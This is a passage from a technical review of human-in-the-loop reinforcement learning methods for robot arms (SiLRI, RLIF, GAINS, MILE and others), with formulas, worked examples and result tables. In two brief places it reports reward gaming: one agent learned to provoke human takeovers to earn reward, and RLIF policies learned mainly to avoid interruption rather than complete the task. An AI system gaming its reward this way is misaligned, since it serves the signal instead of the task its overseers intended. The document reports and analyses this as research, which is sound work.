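An earlier method, ConRFT, has an imitation loss whose weight does not depend on the state. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ConRFT*, used it to fine-tune a *vision-language-action (VLA) model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and has already trained on data from many robots. The policy minimises

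L_actor = w_I · L_imitation − w_Q · Q(s, π(s))

The policy first trains on 20 to 30 demonstrations. When the robot starts to practise and a person can take over, Chen and colleagues lower w_I and raise w_Q. They keep some imitation to prevent sudden changes in the policy that could damage the robot or ruin its performance. Zhao and colleagues give w_I as 0.5 in this stage. According to the published formula, the loss also pulls the policy towards the robot's own past actions, which partly explains the loss's stabilising effect.

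On eight real-robot tasks, ConRFT succeeded in 96.3% of trials on average after 15 to 90 minutes of practice, compared with 65% for HG-DAgger and 31.9% for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL had no pretrained policy, and Chen and colleagues noted that it usually needs more than two hours per task. Its low score therefore reflects the lack of pretraining as well as the lack of an imitation loss.

### From the person's spread to a constraint

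SiLRI trains a separate network to predict what the person would do, using behaviour cloning on the demonstrations and takeovers. For each state, this network outputs an average action h(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which measures how much the person's actions vary. SiLRI needs these predictions because the robot visits many states where the person has never acted.

The robot's policy then has to maximise the return while staying near the person's average action:

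‖π(s) − h(s)‖ ≤ κ · σ(s) for every state s

The constant κ sets how many standard deviations the policy may deviate. This limit follows from a more general one on the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If both policies are normal distributions that vary equally in all directions, their divergence is

KL = ‖π(s) − h(s)‖² / (2σ(s)²) + c/2

where c depends only on the two policies' spreads and is never negative. Requiring KL ≤ ε therefore implies that the distance is at most √(2ε) · σ(s). (The proof by Zhao and colleagues uses a smaller constant, for which the argument works only in the other direction: a policy that meets the distance limit also meets the KL limit.)

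In the steering example, the person steers 10° on average and the best angle is 14°. If κ is 2 and the person's angles have a spread of 1°, the policy may steer at most 12°. If the spread is 3°, the limit is 16°, so the policy can settle at 14°.

However, SiLRI uses consistency as a proxy for quality, and consistent actions can be wrong. If a person makes the same mistake every time, their actions have a small spread, so SiLRI keeps the policy close to the mistake. Actions can also have a large spread because there are two good options. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average action is to drive straight into it. The large spread helps in this case because it lets the critic determine which side the policy takes.

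### The multiplier and the actor loss

SiLRI enforces the constraint with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ(s), a penalty rate that a fourth network learns for each state alongside the actor, the critic and the network that predicts the person's actions. The policy tries to minimise

−J(π) + Σ λ(s) · [ ‖π(s) − h(s)‖ − κσ(s) ]

where J is the expected return and the sum runs over states, while the multiplier network tries to maximise it. If the policy is too far from the person's action, the bracket is positive and λ(s) rises. Once the policy is within the limit, the bracket is negative and λ(s) falls towards zero.

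In practice, the actor minimises

L_actor = [ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − h(s)‖² ] / (1 + λ(s))

Dividing by 1 + λ(s) keeps a large multiplier from producing huge updates. It also gives imitation a share λ/(1 + λ) of the total weight. The last column of the table shows where the policy would settle in the steering example if the Q-value fell with squared distance from 14° at the same rate as the imitation loss rises with squared distance from 10°.

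| Multiplier λ | Weight on the Q-value | Weight on imitation | Steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 14° |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 12° |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 10.4° |

With a limit of 12°, the multiplier would therefore settle at 1 for a spread of 1° and fall to 0 for a spread of 3°. The influence of each term also depends on the scale of the Q-values, which in SiLRI come from a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step.

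The code uses a looser constraint than the derivation, allowing a squared distance of up to 6σ + 0.1. An action has six components, each ranging from −1 to 1. With σ = 0.05, each component may differ from the person's by about 0.26, and with σ = 0.3, by about 0.56.

Two other choices keep training stable. The multiplier network learns 100 times more slowly than the other networks, since nothing else stops λ from growing without limit. The network that predicts the person's actions updates only after 50 new human steps, because constant training could shrink its estimated spread to almost nothing, which would tighten the constraint everywhere.

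In a cabinet-opening task, the average multiplier quickly rose above 1 and later settled around 0.3, which gives imitation 23% of the weight. SiLRI thus reduces the weight on imitation over time, as DAPG does, but without a fixed schedule. The critic learns as in HIL-SERL, so corrections also affect the policy through the Q-values.

### Eight tasks on two robot arms

Zhao and colleagues compared SiLRI with HIL-SERL, ConRFT and HG-DAgger on tasks that included closing a bin, folding a rag, inserting a USB plug and hanging the knot. They collected 20 demonstrations per task and trained each method for 40 to 65 minutes. Objects could move by up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier studies, and the arm could rotate freely.

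On each task, the same operator supervised all four methods under the same rules. The operator completed the first three to five attempts, then let the robot carry on after a serious error until the attempt timed out. If the robot made the same error twice in the same place, the operator stepped in earlier next time. After five failures in a row, the operator gave a complete demonstration. Zhao and colleagues wrote these rules because intervening at every small mistake made the policies too dependent on help, particularly with HIL-SERL and ConRFT. They acknowledged that operators could not follow the rules strictly.

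An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed it without assistance. This matters when comparing learning curves, because those in the ConRFT paper also include successes achieved with human help.

SiLRI reached 90% success 18 minutes sooner than HIL-SERL, in at most half the time. On the cabinet task, it took about 15 minutes, compared with about 25 for ConRFT and 35 for HIL-SERL. The trained SiLRI policies completed the USB and bin tasks faster than the people who had demonstrated those tasks.

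HG-DAgger did better than all the reinforcement-learning methods in the first ten minutes, unlike in the HIL-SERL and ConRFT experiments. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to the larger workspace and longer tasks, which give a learner that depends on reward more to explore. On the knot task, HG-DAgger's success rate later fell to 40% as the operator's fumbling around the hook entered the training data, while SiLRI reached a steady 100% after 60 minutes.

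### Moving the object at the last moment

In further tests, the experimenters moved the object just before the robot reached it or while the robot was pushing it. The table shows success rates over 15 trials without and with this disturbance. In the Push-T task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position.

| Method | Close bin | Push-T | Hang knot | Pick up spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
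| HG-DAgger | 93% → 7% | 53% → 27% | 53% → 27% | 87% → 27% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% → 33% | 27% → 20% | 0% → 0% | 47% → 27% |
| ConRFT | 100% → 47% | 47% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 87% → 60% |
| SiLRI | 100% → 93% | 67% → 47% | 100% → 53% | 87% → 80% |

HG-DAgger's success rate on the bin task fell from 93% to 7%, which shows that an imitated policy can succeed under familiar conditions and still be poor at recovering. SiLRI's success rate fell most on the knot task, where the gripper often failed to close after the arm had moved above the knot. SiLRI trains the gripper only by behaviour cloning, so the reward could not correct this failure.

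HIL-SERL and ConRFT never hung the knot unaided. In the ConRFT paper, however, ConRFT succeeded in all 20 trials of a similar task after 90 minutes of practice instead of 65, and HIL-SERL succeeded in 15%. The zeros therefore show that both methods learn slowly when there is a lot to explore, not that they cannot learn the task. With 15 trials, one success changes the success rate by about 7 percentage points, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

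### What the changing weight contributed

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on the bin task with parts of its actor loss removed or replaced. Performance fell sharply without the Q-value. Without imitation, the policy reached about the same level as the full method but took 13 minutes longer.

They also fixed the multiplier at 0.5. The policy learned quickly at first and closed the bin unaided after ten minutes, but its performance later declined as more poor corrections came in. This supports reducing the weight over time. The experiment does not test whether the weight has to differ between states, because no version used a multiplier that changed during training but was the same in every state. The published curves also show only averages over many states.

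Two operators each trained one policy per method. The skilled one needed 99 steps on average to complete the Push-T task, and the unskilled one needed 125. SiLRI's average success rate stayed at about 74% between 50 and 60 minutes. HG-DAgger averaged 63% after 60 minutes, with a lower confidence limit of 40%. SiLRI was therefore less sensitive to the operator's skill in these runs, though two runs per method give only a rough idea of the variation. Zhao and colleagues also pointed out that even an unskilled person can learn to hang the knot with the robot after a few minutes of practice, while the robot needed an hour.

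### OHP-RL: letting the critic set the weight

In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strength of imitation depends on how much better the critic rates the person's action than the robot's. A network learns a weight g(s), called a *gate*, whose target in states where a person intervened is

g(s) = sigmoid( Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_robot) )

Here a_robot is an action from the current policy, so the gate can close as the robot improves. In states the robot handled alone, training pushes the gate towards zero. The actor's ordinary loss then gains a term proportional to

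g(s) · ( ‖a − a_human‖ − ‖a − a_rejected‖ )

which pulls the policy's action a towards the correction and pushes it away from the action the person overrode. Liu and colleagues use a similar push and pull in PACT, with one weight for all states. PACT reduced the average intervention rate from 47.1% with HIL-SERL to 32.3%.

The gate's target varies less than its formula allows. Success earns a reward of 1, so Q-values stay roughly between 0 and 1, apart from the critic's bonus for varied actions. This limits the target to between 0.27 and 0.73, so it never switches imitation off completely, even if the critic assigns the robot's action a much higher value.

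Mo and colleagues tested the final policies on a real robot arm without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL clearly beat SiLRI only on the ball task. On the bell task, fixing OHP-RL's gate at 0.5 lowered its success from 100% to 76%. A learned gate with a constant target of 0.5 still reached 100%, but its policy took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. Most of the gain in success therefore came from training the gate towards zero where nobody had intervened, and the critic's comparison mainly made the robot faster.

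SiLRI did worse in a second test on the sandbag, in which the operator only moved the arm out of danger instead of guiding it back towards the right path. Its success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. SiLRI may copy a retreat closely because the operator always makes it in the same way, even though it brings the robot no nearer to its goal.

### ReF-HIL: no penalty near human actions

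ReF-HIL removes the imitation loss within a region around the person's actions, which Luo, Wang and colleagues call the *Human Action Fence*. A network scores how close an action is to those that people have taken in similar states. An action is inside the fence if its score is at least 90% of the score of a reference action, which comes from a policy trained on successful human attempts. The policy follows the critic inside the fence, but outside it ReF-HIL replaces the critic's estimate with the reference action's value minus a penalty that grows with distance, so the policy moves back towards the fence.

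ReF-HIL also learns a separate value function from successful human experience and uses it as a minimum for the critic's estimate of the reference action's value. This speeds up learning in long tasks that give a reward only at the end. On one recorded cable-routing attempt, after about five minutes of training, the critic's estimates differed from the actual discounted return by 0.14 on average with this minimum and by 0.65 without it.

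The comparison with SiLRI used 60 test attempts per method and task.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10% | 95% |
| Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

SiLRI again did better than HIL-SERL on the tasks that either could learn, but it did worse than HG-DAgger, which it had beaten on Push-T in the SiLRI paper. The new tests used SiLRI's public code on a different robot, and each score comes from a single trained policy. ReF-HIL also had more information than the other methods, because the operator marked states from which the robot could no longer recover, and both of ReF-HIL's value functions learned from these marks.

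Removing the learned minimum lowered success on every task, including to 46.7% on the cable task. Restricting exploration to actions near the human's helped less consistently. Without this restriction, success on the cable task fell by 18 percentage points, but success on the gear task rose to 100% and the robot worked faster. Luo and colleagues suggest that a task needing only small adjustments may gain little from keeping exploration close to inconsistent human actions.

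### Weighting corrections in large pretrained policies

All of these methods except ConRFT train small policies for one task at a time. Large VLA models often generate actions by gradually refining random noise, which makes it harder to use a critic's gradient or a policy gradient. Two recent methods avoid this difficulty by training the policy only to imitate recorded actions, with value estimates determining how each action is used in training.

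Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, multiply the imitation loss for each recorded action by a weight. Their method, HABC, estimates both the probability p of eventual success and the number of steps remaining. The weight is

g = 1 + tanh( (1 − p) · A_v + p · A_e )

A_v measures how much an action improved the chance of success, and A_e measures how many steps it cut from the estimated time remaining, minus the one step it took. Suppose p stays at 0.9. If the estimated time remaining falls from 50 steps to 48, then A_e = 1 and the weight is 1.72. If it stays at 50, then A_e = −1 and the weight is 0.28. With p = 0.1, the same stalled step would get a weight of 0.90, because speed matters little when the robot is likely to fail.

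These weights apply to the robot's successful practice, while failed practice gets a weight of zero. Corrections start with a weight of 1, and in a later phase the formula sets their weights too. Their mean weight stayed close to 1, between 0.95 and 1.1 depending on the task, but the weights of individual corrections varied.

HABC also keeps rescues from inflating the value of earlier mistakes. If a person intervened during an attempt, HABC uses only the part after the last intervention to train the success estimator on the attempt's outcome. The robot's earlier actions therefore get no credit for a success that the person made possible, and the person's actions get no blame for a later failure.

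Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot that packed soft pouches and bags. Policies trained only on 200 demonstrations per task succeeded in 36%, 44% and 12% of attempts on the three tasks. After three rounds of 100 practice attempts, HABC reached 60%, 78% and 22%, more than the other methods with the same training budget. Further rounds raised its best success rates to 92%, 88% and 38%. These rates reflect the extra practice and the choice of the best saved policy, as well as the weighting of corrections.

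Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) took a simpler view of corrections in *π\*0.6*. Their method, RECAP, developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, adds a short text to the policy's input. The text is "Advantage: positive" if a value function rates the recorded action above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to reproduce both kinds of action, so it can also learn from bad data. When the robot works on its own, the input always contains the positive text.

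Amin and colleagues give every human correction the positive label, regardless of what the value function estimates, which is nearly the opposite of SiLRI's approach. They acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, and that even experts correct inconsistently and cannot easily improve details such as speed. They therefore rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice to refine its behaviour.

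The finished policies made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. In the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report that adding practice data and corrections more than doubled successful attempts per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Each round of box training used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with interventions. A round of fine-tuning took an average of about 200 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor. The method therefore needs far more data and computation than SiLRI.

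Training on demonstrations and corrections without the robot's own attempts gave worse results on a laundry task. In another test, two rounds of practice without corrections increased the number of T-shirts folded per hour by 50%. Amin and colleagues did not test other labels for the corrections, so it is unclear whether the policy would have learned more if the value function had been used to reject poor ones.

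## The timing of an intervention as the reward: RLIF and GAINS

A person who corrects a robot clumsily may still be good at noticing when it needs correcting. A passenger who grabs the controls and brakes far too hard behind the parked van demonstrates poor driving, but is right that the car was in trouble. Cloning this correction would teach the car to brake hard behind vans. It would be better for the car to learn to avoid situations in which a passenger feels the need to brake. Several methods train robots to avoid such situations based on when people take over and when they leave the robot alone.

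### Silence as approval

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). EIL assumes that the supervisor considers some actions in some states good enough. The supervisor does nothing while the robot keeps to these, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as it departs from them.

EIL learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action, and the robot picks the cheapest. Each drive puts three kinds of constraint on this cost:

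- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the actions that the supervisor let pass
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last few actions before a takeover
- Q(s, a_h) < Q(s, a) during a takeover, where a_h is the supervisor's action and a is any other

The training loss is the amount by which the network violates these constraints. Suppose B is 0, and the network assigns a cost of −0.2 to holding straight shortly before a takeover. The cost should be positive, so the loss is 0.2. If the network then assigns a cost of 0.4 to the supervisor's left turn and 0.1 to holding straight, the loss is the difference, 0.3.

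EIL does not use TD learning, so the experimenters have to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 steps, or about three metres of driving, because their car planned 15 steps ahead.

With only the third constraint, EIL would be a form of HG-DAgger. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the paper, uses a small example to show a problem that HG-DAgger doesn't correct. A robot can turn left or right at a junction. If it turns left, it reaches a second junction, where the supervisor always takes over and turns left again. A policy that turns left at both junctions copies every correction but still causes a takeover every time. HG-DAgger would leave this policy unchanged, whereas EIL labels the first left turn as bad.

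They also trained a one-tenth-scale model car to drive round a sharp corner. The table shows how many steps of data each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how jerkily the final policy steered.

| Method | Human-controlled steps | Total steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
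| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less data, but its car weaved from side to side because most of its training data showed abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth driving that nobody interrupted. In simulation, EIL needed the least data of the methods tested.

In the simulated tests, a supervisor that was too strict also caused problems, because it took over before the car could make informative mistakes and had to supply more data. One that was too lenient gave too little feedback. Inconsistency did harm in a racing game, where the supervising program often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger initially learned faster than DAgger there, but then stopped improving.

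### RLIF: a penalty for being interrupted

RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback), which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the timing of an intervention into a reward. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0, including those the person controls. All transitions go into the replay buffer, and an unmodified version of RLPD, the off-policy algorithm that HIL-SERL also uses, learns from them.

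TD learning replaces EIL's fixed window. Suppose the car's policy is to hold straight, which will lead to the −1 penalty in 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding straight is worth −0.99²⁰ = −0.82. If steering left leads to no takeover, it is worth 0. The penalty shrinks gradually with distance from the takeover, so nobody has to decide where the mistake began.

In the preliminary experiment for PVP, a reward of 1 for human control taught an agent to provoke takeovers. RLIF's negative reward removes that incentive, but the agent may instead learn to do nothing objectionable without doing anything useful. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, saw signs of this in a simulated cabinet-opening task. RLIF with its original reward did as well for about 3,000 steps as RLIF with an added reward for success and a penalty for safety violations, but then deteriorated rapidly. They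 concluded that it had learned mainly to avoid takeovers. A supervisor who also took over whenever the robot wasted time might have prevented this, but operators could intervene at most five times per attempt.

### The assumption about when people step in

RLIF works only if takeovers tend to follow bad actions. Luo and colleagues model the supervisor with two policies. The supervisor acts according to an *expert policy*, which may be poor, but judges actions by the Q-values of a *reference policy*, which may be much better. A person who parks badly, for example, can still tell when somebody else is parking badly. The probability of a takeover is

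β if Q_ref(s, a_expert) > Q_ref(s, a_robot) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

where δ is the gap that the supervisor tolerates and β is close to 1, such as 0.95. In the van example, suppose the supervisor would steer left, worth 0.86, and tolerates a gap of 0.1. If the robot holds straight, worth 0, the supervisor takes over with a probability of 95%. If it hesitates, worth 0.84, the probability is 5%.

Luo and colleagues then bound how far the learned policy falls short of the optimal one. Let V be a policy's expected return from the start of the task, and let ε be the share of visited states in which the learned policy's action differs from the expert's or from the reference policy's, whichever share is larger. Then

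V_optimal − V_RLIF ≤ min(V_optimal − V_ref, V_optimal − V_expert) + δε / (1 − γ)

Their bound for DAgger has no reference policy:

V_optimal − V_DAgger ≤ V_optimal − V_expert + δε / (1 − γ)

Suppose the optimal policy has a value of 100, the reference policy 95 and the expert 60, with δ = 1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. The last term is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 in both formulas. The bound is 5 + 5 = 10 for RLIF and 40 + 5 = 45 for DAgger.

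Luo and colleagues' inference that RLIF is "at least as good as DAgger" does not follow, because both results are upper bounds on the shortfall. A shortfall of 9 for RLIF and 3 for DAgger would satisfy both. Luo and colleagues also construct a problem with one state and two actions to show that the bounds are tight, meaning that a policy can do as badly as the bounds allow. But in the same problem, a policy that always picks the better action also satisfies the conditions and has no shortfall.

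The comparison has two other weaknesses. The bound for DAgger describes a policy that maximises RLIF's reward under a supervisor who judges by their own policy, rather than a policy trained by DAgger's supervised learning. The proof for RLIF also assumes a stricter supervisor than the formula for takeovers does. In the proof, the supervisor takes over whenever the robot's action is more than δ worse than the *reference* policy's, whereas the formula compares the robot's action with the supervisor's own. Suppose the supervisor would brake behind the van, worth 0.50, and the robot does something worth 0.60. Under the formula, the supervisor would probably leave the robot alone, although steering left is worth 0.86, so the robot would have little incentive to become as good as the reference policy. The bound of 10 therefore requires people to step in even when they would do worse than the robot.

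The conclusion is still plausible for poor experts, since a policy trained to imitate an expert that scores 60 is unlikely to score much higher. The experiments are stronger evidence for it than the theorem is.

### Results with good and bad supervisors

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks: turning a pen in a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. The supervisors were trained programs of varying skill. The table shows success rates for the pen task and scores for the other two, where 100 matches a good expert. "Value-based" takeovers follow the formula above, and "random" ones can happen at any step.

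| Task | Supervisor's level | RLIF, value-based | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 | 36 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 20 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 | 39 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

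With well-timed takeovers, RLIF did far better than its weakest supervisors, while HG-DAgger and DAgger got much worse as the supervisor got worse. But RLIF also learned from expert data. Its replay buffer started with 10 to 50 trajectories from expert datasets, and a policy cloned from these scored between 44 and 65. HG-DAgger and DAgger started with the same data, but their supervisors took over when the robot's action differed too much from the one they would have chosen. Only RLIF's supervisors could convey a better policy's judgement through the timing of their takeovers.

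That judgement mattered more than the supervisor's skill. On the walker task, Luo and colleagues kept the weakest supervisor and changed the reference policy it used to judge actions. RLIF scored 103 with a reference policy at level 110, 67 at level 60 and 34 at level 10. With the best reference policy, replacing the weakest supervisor with the strongest raised the score only from 103 to 109.

Random takeovers carry no information about the robot's mistakes, and they lowered RLIF's score in every row. Its remaining performance probably came from the demonstrations and the supervisor's actions in the replay buffer. The demonstrations all have a reward of 0, while the robot's own steps sometimes get −1, so TD learning favours the demonstrated behaviour. HG-DAgger did better with random takeovers than with its usual ones in some tests. With the strongest walker supervisor in control about 85%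 of the time, HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF.

Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human supervisor, starting from five imperfect demonstrations per task. The first task was to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, using camera images. RLIF reached 100% success in six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation. The second task was to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and RLIF reached 95% success in seven rounds. Takeovers are especially useful for this task because it is hard to program a reward for unfolding cloth. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so even 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

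### How consistently people time their takeovers

RLIF penalises one step per takeover, so if the operator reacts late, the penalty falls on the wrong step. To see how consistently people time their interventions, Zhang and colleagues showed two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would have intervened.

More than half the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second. For the second operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds. A robot that takes ten actions a second would take 33 in that time. However, the operators were watching recordings, and by the second viewing they knew how each one ended, so their timing might be more or less consistent when supervising a live robot.

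Delay can also hurt methods that don't use the timing of interventions. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid with equal amounts of expert data, varying only how late the expert stepped in. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with moderate ones and 3,343 with long ones. Late corrections show how to recover from a serious error, but not how to avoid the small one that led to it.

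EIL did worse than HG-DAgger in one test with human supervisors. On a simulated four-lane highway, every EIL drive ended in a crash or off the road, after an average of 130 units. HG-DAgger averaged 510 units and failed in 85% of drives. EIL treats actions well before a takeover as good enough, so when the person reacts late, it counts some of the mistakes as approved. On a roundabout, EIL did better, failing in 30% of drives compared with 36% for HG-DAgger.

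In Zhu and colleagues' own method, the person rates afterwards how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The method then learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving. If someone who tolerates errors up to level 2 takes over after one stretch, and someone equally or less tolerant lets another pass, the first stretch should have the higher total cost. The policy learns both to imitate the person and to avoid high-cost actions. On the highway, it drove 928 units and failed in 34% of drives. With less accurate ratings of the delay, it drove 706 units and failed in 58%. Rating the takeovers is extra work for the person, although they can do it after all the driving is over.

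A simpler remedy is to spread the penalty over several steps. *Res-HIL*, which combines takeovers with a task reward, subtracts λρⁱ from the reward i steps before the last autonomous step, where ρ is at most 1. With λ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and a window of three steps, the penalties are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, counting back from the takeover. *Res-HIL* penalises only the first few takeovers in each attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success. This shaping made training substantially more efficient, but someone again has to choose the window's length.

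### GAINS: predicting a range of returns

If people step in at different times after the same mistake, the same action can lead to very different returns. GAINS, the method Zhang and colleagues developed after their timing study, predicts the whole distribution of returns, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only the average. The reward is 10 for completing the task and −1 for the step before a takeover. In simulation there is also a reward of −1 for a safety violation, and on a real robot all other steps get −0.05 each.

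Two critics each estimate 25 *quantiles* of the return. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below one time in ten. When GAINS calculates a TD target, it discards the two highest of the 50 estimates to counteract overestimation.

GAINS also uses the distribution to choose actions cautiously during training. The policy proposes several actions, and the robot takes the one with the best average over the lower part of its distribution. Suppose one action always returns 6, while another returns 10 in 70% of cases and −1 in the rest. The second has the higher overall average, at 6.7. But over the worst half of outcomes, it averages

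(0.3 × −1 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.5 = 3.4

so the robot chooses the first. If it considered the worst 90% instead, the second action would average 6.3 and win. Zhang and colleagues used the worst 50% or 70%, depending on the task. When they tried 90%, the robot learned less efficiently, and with 10% it became so cautious that it learned slowly.

A third change allows larger updates to the critic. Distributional critics commonly give all errors larger than 1 the same effect, so that outliers do not dominate training. GAINS raises this limit to 10, the reward for success. An error of 8 then has eight times the effect of an error of 1, and the value of a rare success spreads faster.

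### What GAINS gained

Zhang and colleagues built HIL-RM, a benchmark of four simulated tasks. People decided when to intervene, but pretrained policies supplied the corrective actions, so the benchmark includes human timing errors without clumsy human corrections. The researchers had trained the policies for two of the tasks, arranging boxes and straightening a rope, with GAINS itself, because a standard algorithm learned too slowly. All the methods received corrections from the same policies, but GAINS led most clearly on these two tasks, so it may have benefited from corrections that resembled its own behaviour.

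On the box task, GAINS succeeded in 94% of trials, which Zhang and colleagues report was 44% higher than RLIF and 67% higher than HIL-SERL. They had given RLIF the same rewards for success and safety, so a lack of those rewards does not explain its lower success rate. On the two easier tasks, picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, AWAC did about as well as GAINS. AWAC mainly imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated value, and probably benefited from the reliable corrections. When the experimenters disturbed the trained policies, for example by adding noise to their actions, GAINS still succeeded in 80% of trials on average.

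In two real-robot tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, people decided both when to intervene and what actions to take. GAINS reached over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes and completed the tasks faster than the people who had demonstrated them. RLIF did poorly with the USB plug. Zhang and colleagues suspected that operators had intervened late or inaccurately because they could not see the socket clearly.

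The experiments show that GAINS learns well from imperfect supervisors, but not how much of its advantage comes from handling their inconsistency. On the box task, removing cautious action selection lowered success by 13% and added 28 safety violations during training. Using an ordinary critic that predicts only the average also lowered success. Restoring the usual limit on large errors cut success by 31%, but that limit concerns the size of the reward rather than when people intervene. None of the tests compared consistent with inconsistent takeovers, and the return distribution combines the effects of timing with those of task failures and safety violations.

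### MILE: a model of the decision to intervene

RLIF and GAINS penalise the robot for a takeover without modelling the person's reasons. In 2025, Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, built such a model and used it to learn a policy by imitation, without a reward. They assume that people step in when their own action seems enough better than what they *expect* the robot to do, since they usually cannot see the robot's action before it happens. Taking over also requires effort, which the model represents as a cost c. If the person would take action a_h, the probability of a takeover is

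Φ( Q(s, a_h) − average of Q(s, a′) − c )

where a′ is an action that the person expects from the robot, and Φ turns the result into a probability, as in SPReD.

The robot does not have access to these Q-values. MILE assumes that people choose better actions more often, with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's Q-value. The difference between two actions' Q-values then equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the van example, suppose that c = 2 and that the person would steer left with probability 0.80, hesitate with probability 0.18 and hold straight with probability 0.02. If they want to steer left and expect the robot to hold straight, the difference is ln(0.80 / 0.02) = 3.7, and the probability that they take over is 95%. If they expect it to hesitate, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 31%.

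MILE trains two networks together. One is the robot's new policy, which stands in for the person's policy in the formula, and the other predicts what the person expects the robot to do. The loss has two parts with equal weight:

- how badly the model predicts whether the person took over at each step
- how improbable the policy considers the person's corrective actions

The first part lets MILE learn from moments when nobody intervenes. In those cases, training lowers the predicted probability of a takeover, which moves the policy's rating of the robot's expected action closer to its ratings of the alternatives. After training, the robot needs only the policy.

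In four simulated tasks, MILE trained on 15 episodes and had the best result in each, tying with RLIF on one and with three imitation methods on another. RLIF had no more takeovers to learn from than MILE, and it usually needs far more data. The walking experiments, for example, involved 500 trajectories. MILE also had an advantage because the simulated supervisors decided when to step in according to MILE's own model.

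Tests with people avoid that problem. A real robot arm learned to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. It reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the imitation methods barely improved. Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the robot. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that nobody would intervene. The people took over in roughly 30% to 40% of steps, so that guess would be right roughly 60% to 70% of the time.

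MILE considers only the current state, so it cannot represent a person who waits to see whether the robot recovers from a mistake by itself. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limitation, which RLIF's model of the supervisor shares. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real takeovers tend to follow a period of stalled progress.

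## Interventions as a bonus for exploration: Q-OIL and its study of human supervisors

RLIF and MILE are both based on the assumption that people step in when the robot's current or expected action looks worse than what they would do themselves. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded people supervising a robot and found that this assumption fitted their behaviour poorly. They used the recordings to build a different simulated supervisor and a learning method, Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning). Q-OIL gives a small bonus to the actions a person takes during a takeover, so that the robot tries them more often.

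### What eight supervisors did

Eight people, all familiar with operating robots by remote control, supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks from Robomimic. The arm learned with HIL-SERL while they watched, and they could take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, and the supervisors controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

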